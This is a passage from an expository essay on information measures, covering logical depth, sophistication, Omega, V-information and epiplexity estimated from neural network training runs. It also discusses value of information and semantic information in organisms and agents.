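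The first n bits of Omega are enough to reconstruct the whole table. A computer can run all programs side by side, adding 1/2^L to a running total whenever a program of length L halts. Eventually the total reaches the number given by Omega's first n bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 1/2^n and push the total above Omega.

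These n bits of Omega look like coin tosses, and no program much shorter than n bits can print them. Such a program would lead to the same contradiction as one that computes K, because it could work out everything that programs of up to n bits print and then print a string that isn't on the list. Since the bits can't be compressed, the fastest program that prints them is also about the shortest, which makes Omega shallow.

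The table, by contrast, is extremely redundant and extremely deep. For n = 30 it has about two billion yes-or-no entries, which reduce to roughly 30 bits of Omega plus a fixed decoding program. But the decoder has to wait for the running total to reach its target, and this wait grows faster than any function of n that a computer can calculate. The table is deep because no description of similar length avoids the wait. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) points out that, by the slow growth law, the table stays deep if every answer in it is reversed, so depth, like K, does not distinguish the table from its negation.

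Omega contains the same answers as the table, but extracting them takes a long computation. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation when a computer receives it as input. Such an object doesn't contain evidence that anyone has done the computation, and it may even be random. The axioms of geometry are like Omega because they determine every theorem, but the reader still has to derive the theorems. A book of theorems and proofs is more like the table because it contains the results of that work, though K and the logical theories of information don't count the work.

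### How depth relates to sophistication

*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* shows that a string's depth, which is measured in steps, nearly equals its sophistication, which is measured in bits, once the steps are converted into bits. The conversion replaces a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long and then halts. The two values then differ by at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, if the significance level may shift by a similar amount.

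This conversion greatly shrinks differences in running time. A very short program can count to a trillion, and one that counts to 10^100 is hardly longer. After the conversion, a one-second computation and one as long as the age of the universe differ by less than 100 bits. So any text produced by a feasible process almost certainly has very little sophistication, while its depth could be anything from a millisecond to billions of years. Depth measured in steps is therefore more useful for comparing real books.

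Ay and colleagues found a similar relation between effective complexity and depth, with a sharp threshold at the number of bits needed to describe the number K(x). For a string of a million bits, that is at most about 20 bits plus some constants. Apart from some badly behaved strings, those with effective complexity above the threshold have astronomically large depth, greater even than a tower of powers whose height is K(x). Below the threshold, depth can be as low as the time needed to print the string, and random strings are just below it.

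The proof is by contradiction. If a string with high effective complexity had a nearly shortest program that finished within the time limit, it would be a typical member of the set of all strings with programs that short and that fast. That set is easy to describe, so the string's effective complexity would be low.

### A trillion hashes

Depth doesn't measure intellectual work, because a text can be deep without having taken much thought. A hash function can produce such a text. It is a fast program that scrambles any input into a fixed number of bits, say 256, and nobody knows how to predict its output without running it. To make the text, a computer starts with zero, applies the function a trillion times, feeding each result back in, and writes down every billionth result.

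The list has 1,000 entries and 256,000 bits, but a program of a few thousand bits can produce it. At ten million hashes a second, this takes a little over a day. If the calculation has no shortcut, a program can skip a thousandth of the work only by including one of the entries, which costs it 256 bits. The list is then about a trillion steps deep with more than 200 bits of significance, and somebody who studies it for years will learn nothing but the list. (The final result alone would be shallow, because its 256 bits are fewer than the hash program takes.)

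The example depends on there being no shortcut, which is very plausible but unproved. Bennett connects the lack of proofs in this area to the open question of whether P equals PSPACE, that is, whether every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. Even if a shortcut existed, the claim about intellectual work would still fail, because Bennett also constructs strings that are provably deep but have no use except as examples of deep strings. A program produces such a string by simulating all computations up to a huge time limit, then printing the first string that those computations are too unlikely to produce.

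Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and also makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. The hash list doesn't meet this definition. The halting table does, because we can use it to answer many other questions. Omega is too slow to use, so it isn't wise. A good mathematics textbook might be, because its theorems shorten the proofs of other theorems. But the mathematics of depth doesn't define which families are interesting, so somebody has to decide.

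Depth also doesn't distinguish insight from brute search. Bennett mentions the problem of coloring a 17-by-17 grid with four colors so that no rectangle has the same color at all four corners. A computer might find a coloring after months of trial and error, or a mathematician might quickly see how to produce the same one, but its depth would be the same either way. If the mathematician's idea is a short rule that fills in the grid quickly, the coloring was shallow even before anyone discovered the rule. A solution takes only 578 bits to write down, too few for its depth to be reliable, but the same argument applies to larger grids.

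The same is true of chess. A long table of perfect moves would be very deep if exhaustive search were the only short way to compute it. Any concise and fast method of perfect play would make it shallow. (Systems that learn the game from its rules alone have found good shortcuts, though not perfect ones.)

*Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) describes a variant called parallel depth, which counts the steps taken by a machine with many processors working at once. A million processors can test a million candidates in about the time of one test, so a brute-force search of that size adds little parallel depth. The hash list keeps all its depth, even though it is the more pointless of the two calculations, because each hash depends on the one before.

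No program can compute depth in general, because doing so requires knowing the shortest programs. One can prove that a string is deep, with an enormous amount of work, but not that it is shallow, because a slow, short program for it may have gone unnoticed. *Feasible Depth* replaces general computers with much weaker machines that have a fixed, finite memory. Deep sequences provably exist for these machines, and a version of the slow growth law holds, but the machines are far too limited to represent the work behind a proof.

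### What Bennett wanted to measure

Bennett was asking a question about physics, and most of these objections are to a claim he didn't make. If a sealed aquarium of lifeless chemicals sits under a lamp for a very long time and ends up containing fish and green plants, something has increased, and Bennett wanted to know what. It isn't free energy, the energy available to do work, because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of that than a human body. It also isn't the ability to do something complicated, because a dead body, a fossil or a book does nothing and still seems complex.

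Bennett answered that such objects contain evidence of a long and eventful history. Age alone does not make an object deep. An old rock may contain isotopes that show when it solidified, but it is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate its aging. A fossil is deep because it makes sense only as the result of a long evolution.

Depth also avoids a problem with sophistication. A textbook's sophistication could depend on whether the universe is the output of a simple random process. Bennett imagines a history of the Earth in which a short program that generates random-looking numbers determines the outcome of every chance event. The plants, animals and books of that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be about as deep as ours.

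This makes depth a poor way to rank texts. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can and called it a "trivial and worthless byproduct" of biological evolution, yet judged it nearly as deep as the civilization that made the beer. When asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett said the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". A long enough collection of shopping lists would probably be almost as deep as a physics textbook, because most of the history needed to explain either is the evolution of people who can write.

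## What a reader with limited computation can learn

Logical depth measures the computation that went into a text. It doesn't measure how much a reader can learn from the text, which depends partly on how much computation the reader can do. Someone with unlimited time could work out perfect chess from the rules alone, but everyone else has to learn openings, tactics and endgames from other sources.

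AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any human player. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a puzzle about information. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is also a short program, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. Information theory seems to imply that the network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the training method.

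One reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X lowers the surprisal of W on average. If somebody calculates Y from X alone, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Suppose W is a car's number plate, X is a blurred photograph of it and Y is a sharpened version of the photograph. The sharpened version may be easier to read, but it can't contain more information about the plate than the blurred one does.

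Kolmogorov complexity (K) has a similar limit, because applying a fixed rule to a string can increase its K by little more than the length of the rule. The K of AlphaZero's network is therefore no greater than the length of the program that trained it, including the rules of the game and the seed for its random numbers.

By the same reasoning, text that a language model writes should add no information to its training data, yet developers use such text to train better models. Finzi and colleagues accept the theorems but say these describe an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, knowing the rules of chess is enough to know how to play well.

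### Restricting the predictors

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed predictive V-information, a measure for readers with limited computation. V is the set of predictors a reader can use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that any predictor in V can reach on Y, and H_V(Y given X) is the lowest loss when the predictor can see X.

V-information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

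If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, calculation can increase V-information. Suppose X is the product of two random 1,000-bit prime numbers, and Y is the smaller prime. X determines Y, so their mutual information is nearly 1,000 bits. But if the predictors in V have only an hour to run, the V-information is practically zero because they can't factor X. If somebody with an enormous computer factors X and writes the smaller prime next to it, the V-information rises to nearly 1,000 bits, even though X already determined that prime.

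V-information requires a target Y, so it suits questions such as how much a doctor can learn about a disease from a scan. It doesn't give a total for everything a reader might learn from a text. Finzi and colleagues add that V-information limits only a predictor's running time, not the time needed to find the predictor, so the best predictor in V may be one that nobody could train.

Their main objection is that V-information is built from losses, and a loss measures only what remains unpredictable. For example, English prose could have the same loss, 1 bit per character, as a source that alternates between a full stop and a random choice from four letters. A reader can learn the alternating pattern in seconds, but learning to predict English takes years.

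### The shortest description that runs in time

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much a reader with limited computation can learn. It adds a time limit T to the two-part code.

The model is a program P. Within T steps, it must be able to calculate the probability of any possible text, and it must also be able to produce random texts with those probabilities. Among all such programs, we choose the one that minimises

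length of P + average of log2(1/P(X))

where X is the output of the source. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of X, and the average surprisal that remains is its time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues usually take X to be a whole training set, because a single page is too short to justify a large program.

A source of random pages has a time-bounded entropy of 4,755 bits per page and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign every character the same probability. A source that only repeats "ab" is close to zero on both measures. A collection of physics textbooks should have plenty of both, because a program that predicts them well has to include a lot about English and some physics.

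Adding a time limit to sophistication would give the same tiny score to every string that a fast program can print. Ordinary sophistication excludes the model "run whatever program comes next" because it doesn't always halt. With a time limit, one can add a timer to this model so that it always halts. The timed model is very short and works for all of these strings. Finzi and colleagues therefore defined epiplexity through the prediction of a source rather than through programs for single strings.

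Giving the reader more time never increases the shortest combined length of the program and the information it leaves unexplained, because every program the reader could already run is still available. Either part can still grow or shrink. Extra time often lets the reader use a larger program that leaves less unexplained, but it can also make a much shorter program practical.

### Why encrypted text counts as noise

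A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. For a good generator, no fast test can distinguish the output from coin tosses except with a negligible advantage ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an output of n bits and any time limit that grows as a power of n,

time-bounded entropy ≥ n − 2 − nε

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. The output is therefore almost pure noise to a fast reader.

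The proof turns a good predictor into a test for the generator's output. Suppose a fast program could often save 20 bits or more on that output. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the program can save that much on at most one in 2^20 of all possible strings. Anyone who saw a large saving on an unknown string could then conclude that it came from the generator. No such test exists, so no fast program saves more than a bit or two on average. A tiny program that treats all strings as equally likely already encodes each one in n bits, so the shortest description can't include a large program.

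If a pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of its output is at most 128 bits, and the Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly more because it includes the length of the generator. The time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits, so for a reader with limited computation, a deterministic calculation has created almost that much randomness.

Many modern ciphers combine the text with a pseudorandom string, so the theorem covers the encrypted page. For a reader without the key, the page has about 8,000 bits of time-bounded entropy, if each character takes 8 bits, and almost no epiplexity. A reader with the key can quickly undo the encryption and learn as much as from the original. None of the earlier measures built on K separates these two readers so clearly. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved.

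The theorem also averages over random keys, so its result need not hold for a library encrypted with one fixed key. No program can contain the right key if the key changes at random, but if the key is fixed, one of the programs that run fast enough contains its 128 bits and gives by far the shortest description of the whole library. The library would then have a high epiplexity, although nobody without the key could learn anything from it. This happens because the formal definition limits how long a program runs but not how long it takes to find that program. Finzi and colleagues see a similar fault in V-information. Their practical estimates avoid the problem because they count training time, and no ordinary training would discover the key.

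The page of pi has almost no epiplexity, whether or not the reader discovers how to generate the digits. A short program can print them quickly, and a network that doesn't find this program can't distinguish them from noise. The negated page scores about the same as the textbook page, because a reader can add or remove "it is false that" with very little computation. Epiplexity improves on the older measures where they fail to account for limited computation, but it is no better at detecting falsehood.

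### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search through every program that runs within the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Listing a network's parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, because the list for a billion-parameter network would have a billion entries even if the network had trained on only three sentences. The researchers therefore describe the training that produced the network, in one of two ways.

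Prequential coding uses the loss curve. The network predicts each passage before training on it, so the losses add up to the length of a code for the whole training set. Suppose the losses on four passages are 400, 250, 210 and 200 bits, and the finished network would need 200 bits for each. The total is 1,060 bits, of which 800 would remain even for the finished network. The other 260 are the estimate of what it learned:

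epiplexity ≈ sum of (loss when first seen − loss of the finished network)

On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve and above its final value. The Wikipedia compression contest counts the entire area under the curve, while this method splits it into structure and noise. The loss never falls on random text and falls almost at once on repetitive text, so the area above the final value is small for both.

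The prequential estimate is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Suppose the code for the network and its training text takes 100 bits, and the code for the text given the network takes 80. The estimate is therefore 20 bits. If the shortest possible codes were 90 and 50 bits, the network would contain 40 bits. Even if the estimate were right, it would show only that a program of that length exists, not that it runs within the time limit.

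*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher usually trains on real text, while the student trains only on text it has generated. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of passages, and the teacher selects one so that the choices follow the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on that passage. A receiver with the same starting student network and random numbers can generate the same list, so the sender needs to send only the number of the selected passage.

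That number takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is the average number of extra bits the student needs to encode the teacher's text. If the two agree, almost any passage is suitable, and the message needs very few bits. If the divergence is 20 bits, the teacher may have to search about a million passages. Together, the messages describe the finished student without recording the accidental details of the real text.

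Sending a large network this way could take impossibly long, because the number of passages to search doubles with each bit of disagreement. Researchers who want only the length of the code can skip the search and have the teacher write the passages. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also find that when two networks have the same loss, the one with more parameters often has a much shorter code.

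Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times as large as the requential one. The two estimates mostly ranked data sets in the same order, though they are not guaranteed to. Comparisons between sources are therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate in bits.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits define a rule, so there are 256 rules. They ran three of these rules on rows of 64 cells for 48 steps and trained networks to predict the last row from the first.

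| Rule | What happens to the row | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The pattern shifts sideways | Low | Low |
| 30 | The pattern looks chaotic | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Small objects move and collide | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the pattern to the right. The networks learned this quickly. Their loss on rule 30 didn't fall at all, and their loss on rule 54 fell slowly throughout training. The programs for the three rules are equally long, so their outputs have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity.

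But the result for rule 30 does not fit the formal definition well. Running 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 small updates, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A short program that did this would predict every row perfectly, so the time-bounded entropy would be close to zero. The experiment instead measured what this kind of network could learn from this kind of training. Finzi and colleagues list that restriction as a source of error and expect it to have little effect in most cases, but for rule 30 the effect is very large. They also allow a version of epiplexity that considers only a chosen class of models, which seems to describe what they measured better.

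Another of their experiments shows how much depends on the reader. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and had some networks write out the row after every fourth step before the final one. With little computing, these networks did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly. The direct predictors had to learn about the moving objects and their collisions, and their epiplexity rose with more computing. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly became better, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule. Their epiplexity then dropped abruptly, since the rule is very short.

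A more powerful reader can therefore find less structure in the same data. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare outside such artificial examples. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a risk model learns from simulated market crises. If the model has the simulator's code from the start, the epiplexity of the simulated crises can fall sharply.

This suggests an answer to the AlphaZero puzzle. A player with unlimited time needs only the rules and a short search program, but one with seconds per move needs a large store of patterns to replace the search. AlphaZero's training produced that store through computation. Finzi and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity.

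### The same chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the total information in a pair of messages does not depend on which one comes first:

H(X) + H(Y given X) = H(Y) + H(X given Y)

The order of the data matters to a reader with limited computation. For example, language models predict English better from left to right than backwards. Finzi and colleagues also prove that for some calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when the result comes before the input.

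They looked for the same effect in chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other put the final position first. When the moves come first, the final position is easy to predict because the moves determine it. In the other order, the network has to predict moves that lead to the given position.

The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters. Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. The difference disappeared when the networks had very little compute, probably because they then learned only superficial patterns that both versions share. Even for one reader, a chess record's epiplexity therefore depends on the order in which its parts appear.

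The researchers then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each group 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on hard chess puzzles. The other task was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, and the network that had seen positions first was clearly more accurate.

Finzi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that networks learn more reusable skills from data with more epiplexity. A simpler explanation may be that one network was more familiar with the task's format. The sorting task begins with a position, and only that network had been trained to use a position to predict what comes after it. The advantage vanished on the puzzles, which consisted of moves, a format both networks had been trained on. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra structure helped or only the familiar format did.

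### When the reader has to learn more than the writer used

A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built simpler tasks with the same imbalance.

One experiment ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With five cells hidden, 32 starting rows are possible, and the best possible loss is 5 bits. The networks reached the best possible loss each time, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they were trying every possible starting row and rejecting those that didn't fit. The epiplexity also grew with each hidden cell, although the program that made the data only had to run the rule and leave some cells out.

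Their other task used random sequences built from eight symbols. Each sequence had its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and the network saw all, part or none of this table before the sequence began. With the full table, the network could look up the probabilities. With none of it, the network had to estimate them from the sequence so far. With part of it, the network had to do both, and the epiplexity was highest. The program that generated the sequences always had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything.

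The networks in these experiments learned methods that the source never used. This is good evidence against the general principle people rely on when they argue that a model trained to predict human writing can at best learn what the writers knew. Finzi and colleagues also suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much larger a reader's best program can be than the program that produced the data, but they have not proved it.

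The examples are tiny, however. Working backwards from a few hidden cells is a long way from learning physics that no author understood.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, using 5 billion tokens of each. Each token was one character or pixel, and the networks they trained had up to 160 million parameters. The text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games. The pictures had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was random. Most of that random information specified the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even in the text, structure was a tiny share of the total information.

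For larger data sets, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as it grows and trains on more data. The part that depends on data has the form (D0/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens and D0 and β are constants for each kind of data. The area above the final loss then follows by integration. For a data set of D tokens and unlimited computing, it comes to

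epiplexity ≈ β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1−β)

A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so the network keeps learning for longer. Putting their constants into the formula for a trillion tokens, and converting the results to bits, gives these estimates:

| Data | Epiplexity, in billions of bits | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 patch codes | 14 | 0.3% |
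| Video, patch codes | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 0.2% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 1.3 | 0.03% |

Patch codes replace small groups of pixels with single symbols, which removes much of the fine detail. Finzi and colleagues published their own comparison for a fixed budget of 10^25 arithmetic operations, about what Meta used to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Text also came out highest in that comparison. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text gives models abilities that carry over to many other tasks, while training on images does so less.

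Part of the large gap between text and images may come from the reader. In the smaller experiment, the networks received each picture as a single line of 1,024 pixels, which obscures the relation between pixels in neighbouring rows. The large jump from pixels to patch codes also shows how much the result depends on the form of the data. Text tokens and pixels are not comparable units, and a trillion tokens of text would take a person many lifetimes to read. The estimates in the table also rely on the area method, which is heuristic.

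The figure of 90 billion bits for text is an estimate from the behaviour of networks, and no theorem rules out a much shorter program that predicts the same text just as fast. The proven lower bound is far smaller. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. That logarithm is only about 40 for a text of a trillion bits, and the proof doesn't identify any particular source.

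### Other versions of the measure

Several papers have used the term epiplexity since January 2026, not always with the same meaning. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) ask how much a machine learns per joule. They prefer to define epiplexity as the mutual information between the machine's internal state and a variable Z that describes its environment. The test's designer has to choose Z, so scores are comparable only between machines given the same test.

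This version obeys the data processing inequality, so it has the original puzzle again. If the environment is a fixed game with known rules, Z has no uncertainty, and a machine that teaches itself to play brilliantly has learned zero bits by this measure. When Z isn't available, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend the version by Finzi and colleagues, which doesn't have this problem.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) starts from the same conflict between learning and the data processing inequality. It treats epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available in principle, and studies what a learner must expend to acquire that structure in a limited time. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses quick estimates of epiplexity to choose training data while a model is still learning. *Speculating for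 Epiplexity* (2026) borrows the word for the design of imagined futures. It uses "epiplexity" to mean the reusable part of what people learn from a provocative design, and does not calculate it in bits.

### Structure that doesn't help

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, if the office never changes its random table, the clerk's log of stamped forms has at least 30,000 bits of epiplexity, but a reader who learns all of it learns only how to stamp forms in that office.

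Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, tested this kind of mismatch with two artificial data sets. Each sequence had a long background followed by a short ending with two symbols, each from one of two hidden groups. The task was to tell whether both symbols came from the same group. Data set A had rich, repetitive backgrounds, but only 10% of its endings followed the rule. Data set B had simpler backgrounds, and 95% of its endings followed the rule. Li trained a small network on each data set and tested it on sequences with unfamiliar backgrounds.

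Li's measure of structure ranked A above B in all three runs, but the network trained on B was more accurate in two of them. This is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it may appear, because Li's measure was essentially the lowest loss the network reached on new sequences. In the terms used by Finzi and colleagues, a low loss means little noise and doesn't directly measure how much the network had to learn. Li acknowledges that the measure is a stand-in for the formal quantity. The general point that some structure is more useful than other structure is still sound, and three runs are enough to illustrate it, since nobody claims otherwise.

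Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, found a similar problem with a faster approximation to epiplexity that Zhang and Levin proposed earlier that year. In this approximation, a fixed random network processes an image, and a linear formula predicts a second network's representation of the image. The score depends on the formula's coefficients, and the second network is trained to raise it. Vivekananda and colleagues prove that two representations can have exactly the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows nothing better than guessing.

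They also trained networks on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet. When the fixed network received whole images, a simple classifier using the trained network's features named the right object 3.2% of the time. When the fixed network received partly masked images instead, the figure rose to 7.0%. A new objective that rewarded predictability made the features far easier to predict, but the classifier was right only 3.3% of the time. All these accuracies are very low for ImageNet, so they are weak evidence of what a well-trained system would do.

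## Information measured by its use to someone

Learning the office's stamping table helps only the clerk who works there. Some researchers conclude that information has content only for a system that can use it. On this view, the question of how much information is on a page has no answer until we specify who is reading it and what they want to do.

### One bit about two roads

Suppose snow has closed one of two roads across a mountain, and each road is equally likely to be the open one. A driver who picks the closed road has to turn back and loses three hours, so a driver who guesses loses an hour and a half on average. A one-bit message that identifies the open road prevents that loss, so it is worth an hour and a half to the driver. A million bits of wind readings from a distant airfield are worth nothing to the driver, who would make the same choice after reading them.

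Economists call this quantity the value of information. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define it for a piece of news that changes someone's belief from q to p:

value = expected payoff of the best action given p − expected payoff of the action chosen given q

Both payoffs are calculated using p, the better-informed belief. News that doesn't change the action is worth nothing, however much it changes the belief. For example, an investor might buy only if success is more likely than failure. News that raises the probability of success from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable, but news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worthless, because the investor would have bought anyway. The two changes are nearly equal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.55 and 0.51 bits.

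The value also depends on what people already know. A driver who is 99% sure that the north road is open expects to lose only 1.8 minutes by taking it, so the message about the roads is worth 1.8 minutes on average. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* adds that the value depends on the available options. How much a man will pay to find out whether a used car needs a valve job depends on whether he thinks he can buy the car.

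In one special case, usefulness and Shannon's measure agree exactly. A gambler who bets on coin tosses at even odds and always knows the result in advance doubles the stake every time, so one bit is worth one doubling. A tip that is right three times in four carries 0.19 bits, and the best betting strategy turns it into 0.19 doublings per toss. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe the same relation for populations of organisms in a changing environment. The relation depends on growth that multiplies, so it doesn't extend to quantities that only add up, such as the hours lost on a mountain road.

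### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the goal in such calculations comes from outside the system. If a scientist assigns a goal to a bacterium, the resulting information is meaningful to the scientist but not to the bacterium. They therefore replace the assigned goal with the system's own continued existence, which they can define for any physical object.

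Their method starts by dividing the world into a system and its surroundings and choosing a period of time. The mutual information between the two counts every correlation, useful or not. Next comes an imaginary experiment that scrambles the correlations by pairing each state of the system with surroundings drawn at random. Both the real and the scrambled versions then run for the chosen period, and a viability function measures how well the system has maintained itself in each:

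viability = −(entropy of the system's state at the end)

value of the information = viability in the real version − viability in the scrambled version

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would leave it alive. For an *E. coli* bacterium, one estimate of that fraction is 1 in 2^46,000,000. A system with high entropy could be in so many different states that it is very unlikely to be alive.

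Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If somebody moved them to random forests, more of them would die within a year, so their memories have a high value. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them crumble any sooner. A hurricane is more like an organism in that it needs a constant flow of energy, from warm ocean to cool air. But a hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean would be in about the same condition an hour later, so its correlations with its original surroundings have little value.

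Scrambling everything gives the total value of the correlations but doesn't show which ones matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which makes some states of the surroundings indistinguishable to the system. They look for the version that preserves the fewest bits without changing the system's viability, and call the remaining bits semantic information. If an animal has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival, its semantic information is 1 bit out of 1,001.

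In their worked example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food. This knowledge amounts to log2(5), or 2.32 bits. The agent can reach food in any of the middle three places immediately, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. That takes 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information.

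Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and turns towards any food it detects. They used expected lifetime as the viability function and added increasing amounts of error to the forager's sense of direction. Its lifetime hardly changed until the errors became large enough to make it miss the food, and then it fell steeply. If the forager detects food at distance R and can collect it from distance r, the threshold is

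log2(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits per sighting

A forager that detects food 10 metres away and can reach 1 metre needs about 5 bits of information. Further precision adds almost nothing to its lifetime.

### Information that does harm

The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled. The negated page likewise has negative value for a student who acts on it without knowing it has been negated.

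*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) compares two controllers in a numerical example. Each receives a random yes-or-no signal and has to produce a matching response. Their sensors are wrong 10% of the time, their internal channels 5% and their outputs 10%. The controllers are identical except that one reverses its answer. Both carry the same number of bits at every stage, but the one that reverses its answer succeeds 21.2% of the time and the other 78.8%. A controller that ignores the signal and answers at random succeeds half the time.

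LuValle and colleagues also prove that, in this set-up, a success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits at each stage. Doing better than chance therefore requires information, but you can't tell from the amount whether a controller is helping or doing harm.

### One textbook and three readers

Kolmogorov complexity can also account for what a reader already knows. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x from input y. According to *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025), Kolmogorov's theory defines the information that knowledge provides as the complexity it removes, or K(x) − K(x given y).

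Let x be a physics textbook and y everything a particular reader knows. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is fairly low for an expert, who already knows the laws and derivations and lacks only the wording and the choice of examples. It is higher for a novice, and highest for someone who doesn't know the language, because even the spelling and grammar are new, though this reader will learn the least from the book. Conditional complexity measures how much of a book is new to a reader, which can be very different from how much the reader can take in.

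A better test is how much the book helps with something else, such as an exam. If z is the list of correct answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then

gain = K(z given the reader's knowledge) − K(z given the reader's knowledge and the book)

Suppose the answers look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know physics, and the book settles all of them. Leaving out small constants, the results in bits are:

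| Reader | Without the book | With the book | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone without the language | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

This ranking is more sensible, although the last row assumes that nobody could decipher the language from the book. Because K doesn't count computing time, a long enough book might contain enough information to decipher its language. A negated textbook would also give the novice 1,000 bits, whether or not the novice would think to undo the negation. The result still depends on a goal, because somebody had to choose the exam.

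### Meaning as a structure in a conscious system

In *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), Zaeemzadeh and Tononi reject the idea that meaning depends on use. They rely on integrated information theory, Tononi's controversial theory of consciousness. In their example, Alice sees that the house is on fire, worries about her cat and texts Bob. They locate the meaning in Alice's and Bob's experiences, not in the text message or anything either of them does next.

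The theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside the brain. In principle, a scientist could find this structure by working out how groups of neurons affect one another and identifying the set that is hardest to divide into independent parts. The scientist would then map the causes and effects within that set and how they overlap. Alice's message communicates meaning only if it triggers a similar structure in Bob. If Bob doesn't know her language, he can receive every bit intact and still get very little of the meaning. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) likewise describes an experience as a structure rather than a code, computation, function or process.

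Zaeemzadeh and Tononi disagree with Kolchinsky and Wolpert about cases such as blood pressure. Circuits in Alice's brainstem constantly monitor and regulate her blood pressure, and scrambling that information could kill her, so it counts as semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that it has no meaning for Alice because she doesn't feel it. They say the same of perfect messages exchanged between computers. In their view, a world populated only by digital machines that could do everything people do would contain no meaning.

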